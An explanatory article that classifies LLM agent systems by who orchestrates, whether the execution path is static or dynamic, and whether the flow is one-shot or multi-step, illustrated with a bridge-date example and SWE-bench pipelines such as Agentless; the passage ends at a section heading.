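# Classifying LLM agents by fixed or adaptive execution paths and by one-shot or multi-step interaction

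## What an LLM agent system is made of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent connects an LLM to other software so that some of the model's output triggers actions, such as a web search, a database query or a file edit. The software returns the result to the model, whose next output may trigger another action. Examples include coding assistants that run tests and fix source files, and customer-service systems that look up an order before refunding it.

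Most LLM agent systems consist of a model, a set of tools and a host program. Each tool is a piece of software with a name and a prescribed input format. The host program, also called a harness or scaffold, sends text to the model, runs the tools and stores the history. Systems built from these parts can behave very differently, depending on the order in which the parts run and what determines that order.

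Suppose a user asks, "Bridge A was replaced by another bridge; how many years separate their openings?" The system has three tools: a search engine, a page reader and a calculator. Bridge A opened in 1911 and its successor, Bridge B, in 1968, so the right answer is 57. At the start, the system has neither date nor the name of Bridge B.

### The model call

A model call is one request to the model and the response to it. The host sends instructions, the question and any other text the model needs. The context window limits how much text fits in one call. OpenAI's *Conversation state* defines it as the largest number of tokens a single request can use, counting the input, the output and any reasoning tokens the model generates before its answer.

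An LLM retains nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that its interface works the same way by default, so developers send the full conversation each time. Training sets the model's weights, and calls don't change them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a user falsely writes in a prompt that one of the paper's authors now runs Google, the model will use that claim for the rest of the session, but it won't have the claim when the next user asks about Google's chief executive.

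The host therefore supplies what looks like the model's memory. When the bridge system subtracts one year from the other, the model can use the year 1911 only because the host has resent the page containing it. Providers now offer to store the history on their own servers so that the host doesn't have to resend it. The model still has to receive the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills for all of it as input.

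A long task can fill the window. Anthropic's *agent loop* describes the software behind its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the host replaces older messages with a summary when the window is nearly full. The summary can omit details. If a summary of the bridge task kept the name of Bridge B but dropped the year 1911, the system would have to look the year up again.

### The tool call

A model cannot run a calculator, but it can write a request for one in a format that the host recognises. OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describe the same cycle:

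1. The host sends the question together with a description of each tool: its name, what it does and what arguments it takes.
2. The model's response contains a tool call, which is structured text giving the name of a tool and the arguments for it, for instance the search tool and the query "Bridge A replacement".
3. The host reads the call and runs the tool.
4. The host adds both the call and the tool's output to the history. The output is the observation.
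5. The host sends the enlarged history in a new model call. The response holds either another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats from the third stage, or an answer.

For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers do the host's part, and a single request can set off several searches before a response comes back. A response can also contain several tool calls. If nothing goes wrong, a run on the bridge question might go as follows.

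| Model call | Tool call in the response | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "Bridge A replacement" | A list of pages, the first about Bridge A |
| 2 | Page reader: the first page | Opened in 1911; Bridge B replaced it |
| 3 | Search: "Bridge B opening year" | A list of pages, the first about Bridge B |
| 4 | Page reader: the first page | Opened in 1968 |
| 5 | Calculator: 1968 − 1911 | 57 |
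| 6 | None; the response is the answer | |

Each row's input includes everything above it, so total input grows quickly. Suppose the question, instructions and tool descriptions take 1,000 tokens, and each tool call with its observation adds 500. The first model call has 1,000 input tokens, the second 1,500 and the sixth 3,500. The six calls total 13,500 input tokens, nearly four times the length of the final history. In general, *n* model calls process *np* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens, where *p* is the length of the opening prompt and *g* is the growth per call, so the second term rises roughly with the square of the number of calls.

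The opening prompt can also be large, since tool descriptions count as input. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks in simulated office, shopping and finance software with more than 300 tools, whose descriptions made a prompt of about 30,000 tokens. An average task took 11 rounds of tool calls and therefore 12 model calls, so the host sent the same opening text 12 times, or about 360,000 tokens in total. With caching, at the rates Li and colleagues use, a repeated token costs about a tenth as much as a new one, so the opening text costs about 2.1 times as much as sending it once (1 + 11 × 0.1). They add that the repeated tokens still slow down every call.

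### The orchestrator

The orchestrator decides which component runs next, and it can be program code or the model. In the run above it is the model. The host's code doesn't require a page read to follow a search; it runs whatever tool the model's response names and stops when the response names none. A programmer could instead fix the order in code: search for Bridge A, read the top page, have the model extract the successor's name, search for that name, and so on. The code would then be the orchestrator, and the model would supply a name and two dates. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. In the systems it classes as host-orchestrated, Python code picks the next component and treats the model as a "stateless inference engine".

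Product documentation sometimes uses "orchestrator" differently. GitHub's *The agent loop* calls the command-line program that runs the Copilot coding agent the orchestrator, but describes it as "purely mechanical" and leaves the model to request more tools or stop. By Raj and colleagues' definition, the model is the orchestrator in this system.

### Calls, steps, turns and trials

A call is a single request to the model or to a tool. A step is one action and its result, usually a model call and the tool runs it requests, though in a fixed program a step may be a tool run alone. A turn is one message from a user and everything the system does before it replies. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, after which the system may start again. The bridge run has eleven calls (six to the model and five to tools) and six steps, the last of which is the answer, all in one turn and one trial.

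The term "turn" causes the most trouble. GitHub and Anthropic use it for a single model call and its consequences. In Anthropic's example, an agent repairing a failing test takes four turns after one user message, three with tool calls and a last one with only text. By that count the bridge run has six turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* uses both meanings on one page. It describes a whole run as a single logical turn of the conversation, but its max_turns setting limits the passes through the loop. A published limit of ten turns may thus allow ten user messages or ten model calls, and ten user messages can cost many times as much.

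### Data and control dependencies

The third model call in the bridge run could not have come first because its query contains the name of Bridge B, which the system found only on the page about Bridge A. This is a data dependency, meaning that a later step needs a value that an earlier step returned. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) links one tool call to a later one when the output of the first supplies an argument of the second, as when a customer lookup returns a user ID and an order lookup takes that ID. The bridge run has five such links. Each search supplies the address for the page read after it, the first page supplies the name for the second search, and the calculator takes one year from each page. If the question had named both bridges, neither search would have needed the other, and one response could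 have requested both.

In a control dependency, the result of an earlier step determines which step comes next. Suppose the first search returns a different Bridge A, one in another city that is still standing. Passing a value from that result to the next step doesn't help, because the system has to search again with a narrower query before it moves on to Bridge B. *AgentArmor* (2025), which presents a defence against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, gives a useful rule that control dependencies affect the name of the tool and data dependencies affect its parameters. The bridge example doesn't fit this rule exactly, since the second search calls the same tool with different words. It is still a control dependency because the system only searches for Bridge A again if the first search returns the wrong page.

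Control flow and data flow often occur together. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a program that uses an agent's source code to build one graph of its control flow and another of its data flow. A single command in LangGraph, a library for building agents, contributes to both, since its "goto" part names the next component and its "update" part writes data.

A program written in advance can easily handle a data dependency by using a placeholder for the name of Bridge B and filling it in during the run. A control dependency requires a choice of next step. To handle a wrong page, either the programmer must have foreseen it and written a branch for it, or something has to choose what to do once the page has arrived.

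Sun and Kazakov offer some evidence that the difference shows up inside a model. They trained a small classifier on Qwen3-32B's internal activations to identify which tool calls depended on which others. Swapping an ID in a tool's output for another valid ID hardly changed the dependencies it identified (a standardised effect of 0.06). Replacing an output with an empty result, which forced the agent to change its plan, changed them markedly (0.87). The first result is weak on its own because only 32 of the 120 swaps changed a value that a later call would have used.

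Both kinds of dependency are hard to identify from the record of a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript, or trace, as the complete record of a trial, including the model's outputs, the tool calls and the intermediate results. The table above is a short trace. It gives the order of events, but it doesn't show that the calculator used the second and fourth observations and not the third, or what would have happened if the agent had got a wrong page. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price goes out of date before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step ran in order.

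Researchers who need the links must therefore reconstruct them. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded agent runs to test the servers behind them. Reissuing each call at its recorded time ignores which calls had to wait for others. Guessing the links from timing alone also leads to errors. When model calls in two separate tasks finish at almost the same moment, a tool call in one task can appear to follow from the other. In one set of customer-service runs, Zhao could not tell which earlier database read a later write had used, so linked the write to all of them.

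It is unclear how much the reconstructed links help with diagnosis. Adding them to simple counts of steps and calls helped Zhao predict failure in three of six collections of agent runs. But in a planned comparison, they had no reliable advantage over fake links that joined different steps but kept the same number of connections per step.

### Why classify agents this way

Classifying agents by how their steps are determined helps developers predict costs. A developer can estimate the bill for a system with three model calls written into its code, but a system that loops until the model stops requesting tools may make two calls on one question and forty on another. Raj and colleagues accordingly assign their classes before any run, and hold that the classes directly influence system-level measures such as speed. The classification also helps developers choose a design. OpenAI advises merging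 functions that always run in sequence, so that code handles the second without another model call, and Anthropic advises against a tool where the extra round trip would outweigh the task. The classification matters when comparing systems too, because evaluating an agent, as Anthropic points out, tests the harness and the model together, and a higher score may come from a better arrangement of calls around the same model. It also matters for predictability, because model outputs vary between runs. An agent that succeeds on 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. When model outputs also choose the steps, the number of calls and the tools used can change between trials.

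## Three questions used to classify agent systems

Raj and colleagues, a team from Georgia Tech and Intel, classify agent systems by three questions: whether the model or the host's code chooses which component runs next, whether the path through the components is static or dynamic, and whether the system finishes in one step or takes many. The scheme appeared in November 2025 in a paper then titled *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*. A language model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), while many tools run on the central processor (CPU), and the team wanted to measure how much the CPU limits an agent's performance. They couldn't measure every agent system, so they used the classification to choose a few that differ in structure.

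### Who orchestrates

The bridge run was model-orchestrated, and a script that made the same calls would be host-orchestrated. Some developers use only two categories. Anthropic separates workflows, in which predefined code directs the model and the tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. *Workflows and agents*, a page in the LangChain library's manual, makes the same distinction. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on the Hugging Face site, also classifies systems by what controls the next action during the run, but treats that control as a matter of degree.

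The two-way split pairs code with a fixed path and a model with a flexible one, which is usually but not always correct. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes several partial solutions to a problem and scores them, while ordinary code stores them and picks which one to extend. The host code is therefore the orchestrator, but its choices depend on the model's scores, so nobody can write down the order of the calls beforehand. Conversely, a developer can instruct a model to search, read the top page and then answer. The model is then the orchestrator of a path that the developer wrote, and it will usually follow that path, though nothing forces it to. Raj and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about the orchestrator and the path separately.

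### Static and dynamic paths

An execution path is static if the developer fixes the sequence of components before the run, and dynamic if the sequence depends on intermediate results during the run.

The November 2025 version gives four examples of static paths: LangChain, Haystack, LlamaIndex and WebGPT. The first three are libraries for building systems. Haystack is mainly used to build pipelines that search a document collection and pass the results to a model, and LlamaIndex connects models to a user's own data by indexing it for search. LangChain's early design linked components into chains, such as fetching documents, filling in a prompt and calling a model. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports that this design handled loops poorly and that LangGraph was created in response. LangChain also offers what it calls agents, and *An Automated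 Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says these let the model choose the tools and their order. The static label therefore fits a LangChain chain but not everything built with LangChain.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to answer questions with a text-based web browser. It is an odd fit for the static list because it issues one browsing command at a time (up to 100 in their tests) and chooses when to stop.

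All four dynamic examples are methods rather than libraries. Besides Tree of Thoughts, Raj and colleagues list Graph of Thoughts, Reflexion and LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). Graph of Thoughts adds the ability to merge partial solutions. In Reflexion, an agent that fails writes a note on what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. LATS explores alternative sequences of actions and backtracks from poor ones.

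The word "dynamic" doesn't settle how to classify a program that contains an if-statement. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for designing agent workflows, gives a sharper test, under which a system is dynamic if it constructs, selects or edits part of its structure after the task arrives. A rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" is static, because the developer wrote both the condition and the response. Adding a new checking component only after seeing a failure is dynamic. Writing a plan for a particular question is also dynamic, even if no tool has run yet. This test would make some of the November placements arguable, but a reader can apply it to a program's source code.

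A static path with one branch can run in only two ways, but dynamic paths can vary much more. *DynBranch* (2026), which presents a way to speed up agents by starting likely next steps early, reports 50 distinct paths in 52 requests.

### Single-step and multi-step flows

The remaining question is whether the system's flow, as Raj and colleagues call it, is single-step or multi-step. A single-step system completes the task in one pass, while a multi-step system acts, receives feedback and acts again over many rounds.

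Their single-step examples are chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer; zero-shot tool use, where the model calls a tool without having seen examples of its use; single-turn question answering; and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the system fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Their multi-step examples are WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out tasks such as placing an order; BALROG, a collection of video games; and AgentBench, which tests agents in several environments, including a command line and a database. These three are benchmarks, so they define tasks for agents, not how the agents are built.

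A single-step system makes one pass through its components. Each component may hand its result to the next, so even a chain of seven calls can be single-step. RAG is on the single-step list although it has at least two components, a search and a model call. Raj and colleagues also apply the term to a workload with a tool stage followed by a model stage. A system becomes multi-step when a result reaches a component that can respond by acting again, for instance by retrying, correcting an error or choosing a different move. Two actions are enough to make a system multi-step if the second responds to how the first turned out.

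Other papers use "step" for different amounts of work. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), each round of an agent's loop has a reasoning step and a tool execution step, so the bridge run would have eleven steps instead of six. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), which studies systems where one model delegates work to others, one orchestrator step covers writing an instruction, having a specialist agent carry it out and reading the specialist's report. By that paper's estimate, six such steps match 20 to 30 ordinary reasoning steps.

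"Single-turn" causes a different confusion, because one turn can contain many steps, as in the bridge run. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) contrasts "static, single-turn query-response serving" with agents that loop through tool calls, which combines the questions of path, conversation and flow. An agent that works for an hour on a single request is also single-turn. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) describes Reflexion as improving its answers over "multiple turns" rather than by "one-shot generation", but Reflexion can repeat its attempts without a new message from the user.

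"One-shot" also appears in "one-shot prompting", which means putting one worked example in the prompt. "Zero-shot" in the list above likewise means that the prompt contained no examples. An agent started with a zero-shot prompt can still call tools fifty times.

A one-shot or single-step system acts once and doesn't revise its action after feedback. A multi-step system acts, receives feedback and acts again within the same task. "Single-turn" describes the conversation with the user, not how much the system does before replying. The number of examples in the prompt doesn't affect any of these labels.

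### The grid of path and flow

None of the November examples appears on both a path list and a flow list, so the lists don't show how the two properties combine. The table shows the four possible combinations, using four versions of the bridge system that have the same model, search engine, page reader and calculator. The two static versions are scripts that a programmer wrote for questions about a bridge and its successor, and they take the first bridge's name as input.

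| | One-shot | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Static path | The code searches for Bridge A and reads the top page. The model extracts the opening year and the successor's name. The code searches for that name and reads the top page, the model extracts the second year, and the calculator subtracts. | The code runs the same script with one loop in it. If the model finds no successor on the first page, the code searches again with the word "replaced" added, then with "demolished", and gives up after three tries. |
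| Dynamic path | The model reads the question and writes a plan for it, with a placeholder for the successor's name. The host runs the plan once, exactly as written, and returns the result. | The model requests one tool call, sees the result and chooses the next call, until it has enough to answer. |

If every search returns the right page, all four arrive at 57. They differ when the question or a result is unexpected, and how they differ depends on which one it is.

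Suppose the first search returns the wrong Bridge A, one that is still standing. The static one-shot script then has no successor's name to search for. It either stops with an error or, worse, picks up another name from the page and subtracts the wrong years. The one-shot plan fails in the same way because the model can't change the plan once it is running. The static script with the loop recovers because its programmer expected this error, but it would not recover if the page reader failed on a scanned document unless the programmer had expected that too. The dynamic multi-step system can try a narrower query, open the second result or look for another source, but the model may not notice that it has the wrong bridge.

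Now suppose the pages are fine but the user asks which of three bridges is the oldest. Neither static script can use the result of its first search, because both look for a successor next. The dynamic one-shot system writes a different plan, with three searches and a comparison, and can answer correctly. A dynamic path thus helps with questions that the developer didn't foresee. Multiple steps help a system respond to bad results, although a static system can do so only in ways that someone wrote in advance.

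A system's cell doesn't determine how well it performs. Plain RAG also belongs in the static one-shot cell, but it would do worse on the bridge question than the script. It would search once, find the page about Bridge A and put it in the prompt. The model would have the year 1911 and the name of Bridge B, but not Bridge B's opening year, unless it had learned that in training. The script succeeds because it was designed for this type of question.

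### A classification made before any run

Raj and colleagues call their classification a compile-time characterization. Programmers use "compile time" for what they can establish from the code without running the program. An agent's orchestrator, path and flow are part of its design, so a reader can usually identify them from the code and the prompts. How long a run takes depends on the hardware, the model and the question, and Raj and colleagues measure that separately.

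An example program in LangChain's manual writes a joke about a given topic. One model call produces a draft, and ordinary code checks it for a question mark or an exclamation mark. If the draft contains either, the program ends; otherwise, a second model call adds wordplay and a third adds a twist. The developer declares these components and the connections between them, then compiles the program before running it on a topic such as cats. At compile time, a reader of the code can tell that each run will make either one or three model calls, but not which, because that depends on the draft.

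In Yue and colleagues' terms, the joke program is the template, or reusable design. The part that one run uses, either the single call or all three, is the realized graph. The trace contains the drafts, the outcome of the check and the costs. Every run has a realized graph, even in a rigid pipeline, so having one doesn't make a system dynamic. A system is dynamic if part of its realized graph was not already in the template.

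LangGraph also compiles programs in which the model loops freely, so compiling a program doesn't make its path static. The compiled graph of such a program has only a model component, a tool component and a connection in each direction. It shows that the two will alternate until the model stops, but not how often or with which tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of the computing load that agents create, describes each request as taking one path through an application's graph of branches and loops. It therefore studies the whole distribution of runs, since a single run of such a system shows little about the others.

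We can predict from a system's place in the grid how much a developer can learn about its number of model and tool calls by reading its code before it runs. The static one-shot bridge script always makes two model calls and five tool calls. In the looped script, each extra try adds a search, a page read and a model call, so a successful run makes two to four model calls and five to nine tool calls. The dynamic one-shot system's counts are known once the model has written its plan, before the first search. The dynamic multi-step system's counts are known only when it stops, and a developer who wants a limit has to set one, such as a maximum number of model calls.

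### Classifying by capability or autonomy

Raj and colleagues contrast their scheme with the one in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025), which sorts systems by what they can do. There, an AI Agent is a single system that uses tools to complete a well-defined task, such as answering customers or scheduling meetings. Agentic AI consists of several specialised agents that divide up a larger goal, coordinate and keep a lasting memory, for example to automate research or control a group of robots.

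The two ways of sorting can group the same systems differently. Under Sapkota and colleagues' definition, the plan-writing bridge system and the looping one are both AI Agents, although they respond quite differently to a wrong page. Sapkota and colleagues also cite CrewAI, a library for building teams of agents, as an example of Agentic AI, while *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* describes it as a library for running structured workflows, with a role and a task for each agent. A team whose members always work in the same order has a static path, regardless of its size.

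A classification by capability also goes out of date faster. Putting a stronger model into the bridge loop may let the system answer questions it used to get wrong, but its path and flow stay the same. Replacing the loop with a script changes both, even with the same model. The structural class is more useful for planning servers because it bears on the order in which work reaches the CPU and the GPU, while capability matters more when deciding whether to buy the system.

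Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also classify agents by design rather than capability, but according to how involved the user is. Their five levels are named after the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. To show that the level is a developer's choice, they describe one agent at different levels while keeping the model, tools, environment and request the same. An operator plans the research and asks the agent for summaries, while a consultant comments on a plan that the agent draws up and carries out. An earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues does not separate autonomy from ability in this way. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), its levels of autonomy correlate with how general the AI system is.

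Autonomy in this sense is independent of both path and flow. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs many calculations in the background without supervision. It has high autonomy, and its path could be entirely static. The looping bridge system would have low autonomy if the host asked the user to approve each search, but its path would still be dynamic because the model would choose every step after seeing the previous result.

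## Fixed sequences of model and tool calls

Developers usually build a static path as a chain, a retrieval pipeline, a router or a set of parallel calls, and they often combine these.

### A chain of search, summary and answer

In a chain, each step's output becomes part of the next step's input. A typical chain built with LangChain has one search and two model calls:

1. The code sends the user's question to a search engine, word for word, and receives the text of the top few pages.
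2. The code puts those pages and the question into a prompt that asks for a summary of the relevant facts. The model returns a paragraph.
3. The code puts that paragraph and the question into a second prompt. The model returns the answer.

The chain fails on the bridge question, as plain RAG does, because its only search finds just one of the two dates needed. The summary may also omit the successor's name. The last call's output may state that a date is missing, or it may contain an answer calculated with an unreliable year from the model's training. Neither model call can trigger another search, because the code passes their output on as plain text. The developer could add a second search that takes the successor's name from the summary, but the chain would then run an unnecessary search for every other question.

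This limit comes from the chain, not from LangChain, which developers also use to build agents. The code after each model call shows which kind a "LangChain application" is. A chain goes to a fixed next step, while an agent checks for tool calls and has a route back to the model.

### Retrieval pipelines

A retrieval-augmented pipeline searches a collection of documents that the developer has prepared. Before any question arrives, the code splits them into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning. When a question comes in, the code computes its vector, picks the passages with the closest vectors, puts them in a prompt with the question, and calls a model once to produce the answer.

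The ranking compares each passage with the question, not with other passages. A page about Bridge B has little in common with a question that doesn't name Bridge B, so it may rank low. Retrieving more passages makes the page more likely to be included, but also adds more irrelevant text to the prompt.

A plain retrieval pipeline can perform poorly at software repair. Each task in the benchmark SWE-bench consists of a Python project's code and a real issue reported on GitHub. The system must submit a patch (a set of edits), which is checked with tests the system hasn't seen. The benchmark's creators built a baseline that ranks the project's files by BM25, a formula that scores a file by the words it shares with the issue, and gives the top files to a model that writes the patch. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that this baseline solved 8 of the 300 tasks in the subset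 SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4 and 13 with Claude 3 Opus. With GPT-4, its patches covered the right files in only 47% of the tasks.

Better components improve results a great deal even when the execution path stays fixed. Agentless Lite, a later system, retrieves five files by embedding and asks a model for a patch, repeating the request until the patch is well formed. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) reports that it solved 32.3% of the same tasks.

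### Routers

A router adds a choice at the start. A model call or a simple rule labels the question, and the code runs the branch for that label. A bridge system might have one branch for questions about a bridge and its successor, another for comparing bridges that the user names, and a third for everything else. The comparison branch would fix the problem of the user who asks which of three bridges is oldest.

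Routing fails on questions that resemble those a branch handles but don't fit it. If a user asks about Bridge A and the bridge that replaced its replacement, the router will probably choose the successor branch, which stops one bridge too early and returns a plausible but wrong number. The router has already finished by then and gets no feedback that it chose the wrong branch.

CodeR, a system for fixing GitHub issues described by Martinez and Franch, uses a manager model to read each issue and pick one of four pre-written plans, though the agents that carry out each step run their own loops. MarsCode Agent sends some bugs to a static pipeline and others to an adaptive one. Yue and colleagues treat this kind of selection as the lightest form of runtime adaptation, so a router is dynamic by their test, even though a reader of the code can list every path the router could take.

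### Parallel calls with a merge

Code can also start several calls at once and combine their outputs. If the user names both bridges, the system can search for both at the same time, use two model calls to extract the years, and subtract one year from the other. The user waits only for the slower of the two lookups. This doesn't work for the original question, where one step needs another's output.

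In voting, the code sends the same prompt to the model several times, gets outputs that vary randomly, and keeps the most frequent one. Voting helps when the calls make different mistakes and agree when they are right. But if the code ran the answering call in the retrieval pipeline five times, every call would lack Bridge B's opening year, and the vote would return the most common guess.

### Improving a fixed pipeline before use

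A developer can improve a fixed pipeline between runs without changing it during them. Yue and colleagues define a template as a tuple (V, E, Φ, Σ, A). V is the set of steps, and E is the connections between them. Φ holds each step's settings, such as its prompt and model. Σ is the rule for what runs next, and A lists the changes the system may make to its own structure. Offline optimisation adjusts some of these elements using example tasks and a score, then freezes the result.

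DSPy, a library from Khattab and colleagues, mainly adjusts Φ. The developer declares each step's inputs and outputs, such as a page as the input and an opening year and successor's name as the outputs, and supplies example questions and a way to score the answers. DSPy runs the pipeline on the examples, collects high-scoring runs to use as worked examples in the prompts, tries different combinations and keeps the best. For the summarising chain, this could produce a prompt that reliably preserves the successor's name, but it could not add the missing second search because the steps stay the same.

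AFlow and ADAS search over V and E as well. AFlow writes each candidate workflow as code. It has a model change a promising earlier version, scores the new version on the examples, and uses the score to decide which version to extend next. In ADAS, a model writes whole designs as programs, tests them, and stores them in an archive that it consults for the next design. Either could discover the second search if some of the example questions need one. The design search is adaptive, but it ends before any user asks a question. The result need not be a fixed pipeline, though, since a program that ADAS writes may contain a loop.

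It is hard to say how much there is to gain from better designs. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five agents on SWE-bench Lite that all use GPT-4o but differ in their prompts, tools and workflows. The best agent solved 147 of the 300 issues. At least one agent solved 184, counting all five together, and all five solved only 52. The paper concludes that hand-made designs limit what a model can do. Some of the variation must be chance, however, because five runs of a single agent would also solve somewhat different issues.

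Another difficulty is that a wrong answer doesn't show which step caused it, so developers may edit the wrong one. FlowFixer, the tool in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), tries to infer the faulty component before changing anything. It improved on the repair success rate of the prompt optimiser GEPA by 12.5%.

### Agentless

In 2024, when most research on automatic software repair was moving towards agents that explore a codebase freely, Xia and colleagues built Agentless to test whether that freedom was necessary. Agentless is a pipeline with three fixed phases: localisation, repair and patch validation. The model produces output at each step but never chooses a tool or the next action.

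| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Find files | The issue, the project's tree of file names, and code passages ranked by embedding | Three suspicious files |
| Find classes and functions | The issue and a skeleton of each file, mostly class and function headers | A list of related classes and functions |
| Find edit locations | The full code of the listed items | Four separately sampled sets of locations |
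| Write patches | The issue and the code at each set of locations, with ten lines either side | 40 patches, ten for each set |
| Write a test | The issue and an example of the test format | 40 candidate tests, from which the code keeps one |
| Choose a patch | The patches, the project's existing tests and the new test | One patch |

The new test should print one message if the fault is present and another if it is gone. The code runs all 40 candidate tests on the unrepaired project, discards those that don't reproduce the fault, and keeps the most frequent of the rest. It then selects the patches that break the fewest existing tests, ignoring tests whose results the model predicts a correct fix would change. Of these, it keeps the patches that pass the new test, or all of them if none pass, and chooses among them by majority vote. The model never receives the test results for its patches,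 so it cannot correct them.

Published results differ by version. The first leaderboard entry solved 27.33% of SWE-bench Lite. The revised 2024 paper, which has the most detailed breakdown, reports solving 96 of 300 issues (32.00%) with GPT-4o at an average of $0.70 each. The 2025 conference version, *Demystifying LLM based Software Engineering Agents*, reports 98 issues at $0.68 each.

The breakdown in the revised paper shows that the fixed sequence lost correct locations at each step. For 81.67% of issues, the files chosen in the first step included those the developers edited. The second step kept the right classes and functions for 58.33%, and each set of edit locations from the third step was right for about half. The narrowing also cut the code in view from about 3,400 lines to fewer than 220. Showing the model whole files instead of skeletons in the second step cost seven times as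 much and found the right place less often.

At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 issues, and the pipeline submitted a correct one for 96. A majority vote alone would have picked a correct patch for 77 issues, and adding the existing tests raised that to 81. The generated tests added the other 15 and cost $0.25 per issue, more than a third of the total cost. The pipeline produced a test that reproduced the fault for 213 issues, but only 94 of those tests indicated that the developers' own patch fixed it.

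Agentless beat every open-source system in the comparison. These are the ones that let a model choose at least some of its actions:

| System | Model | Issues solved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.00% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.67% | Not reported |
| Moatless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.67% | $0.17 |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.67% | $1.14 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.00% | $1.62 |
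| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 | 19.00% | $0.45 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.33% | $2.53 |

The other open-source systems Agentless beat were RepoGraph, which adds a map of the code to Agentless, and Aider and AppMap Navie, which Martinez and Franch also class as fixed sequences. Eight closed-source systems scored higher. CodeStory Aide had the highest score, 43.00%, and Isoform, another of the eight, was built on an earlier version of Agentless.

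The lead over SWE-agent with the same model is large, and SWE-agent also used over six times as many tokens. The lead over AutoCodeRover-v2 is only four issues. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compares agents on the same tasks with an exact test, under which a lead of fewer than six tasks can't be statistically significant even in the best case. It also warns about reported costs, one of which was 11.7 times higher than the token counts implied. The costs in the table are each system's own reported figures, so only large differences mean much.

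Xia and colleagues found that their fixed sequence did worse than the closed-source agents they examined when the issue gave no hint of where the fault lay. They attribute the difference to the agents' code search tools.

### Fixed pipelines and adaptive agents after 2024

OpenAI used Agentless to report the coding results of GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human developers, Agentless with GPT-4o solved 38.8%, the best result for that model. Anthropic had already reported 49.0% for a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple tool loop.

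*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that that version of Claude solved about as many tasks in an Agentless-style pipeline (50.8%) as in an adaptive agent (49.0%), although the pipeline chose from 40 patches and the agent had one attempt. Agents using later models scored higher, with 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 74.9% for GPT-5, while the best pipeline in the comparison scored 60.4%. The paper lists no pipeline score for either of those models, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the structure.

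Martinez and Franch sorted the entries on the public leaderboard up to July 2025 by how much freedom the system had. Four of their groups on SWE-bench Verified show the pattern:

| Structure | Entries | Median solved | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stages, no agents | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Fixed stages, with several agents working inside them | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Stages written by people, one agent free to move among them | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
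| No written stages, one agent | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |

Pure pipelines come last, but the comparison is unfair to them because their group includes the benchmark's original retrieval baselines, some of which ran on models that solved under 5% of the tasks. The best entry overall, in the second row, kept its stages in a fixed order but let agents act freely within each one. That row has only five entries, which use a mixture of strong models, so it is encouraging but limited evidence for the design.

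*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compares patches that different systems produced with the same model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless changed 22 lines on average, SWE-agent 102 and OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin) 474, while human developers changed 39. Short patches are easier to review, but Agentless sometimes repaired one faulty place and missed the others. On the hard tasks, developers edited about two files and Agentless about one.

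Ceka and colleagues also counted patches that passed the system's own reproduction test but failed the benchmark's tests. The rate was 4–5% for Agentless and 17–26% for SWE-agent, which they take as a sign that structured validation is more dependable. Part of the difference may come from how they calculate the rate. They divide by all tasks with a patch, so a system whose patches seldom pass its own test will have a low rate whatever the quality of that test.

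### Training a model on the pipeline first

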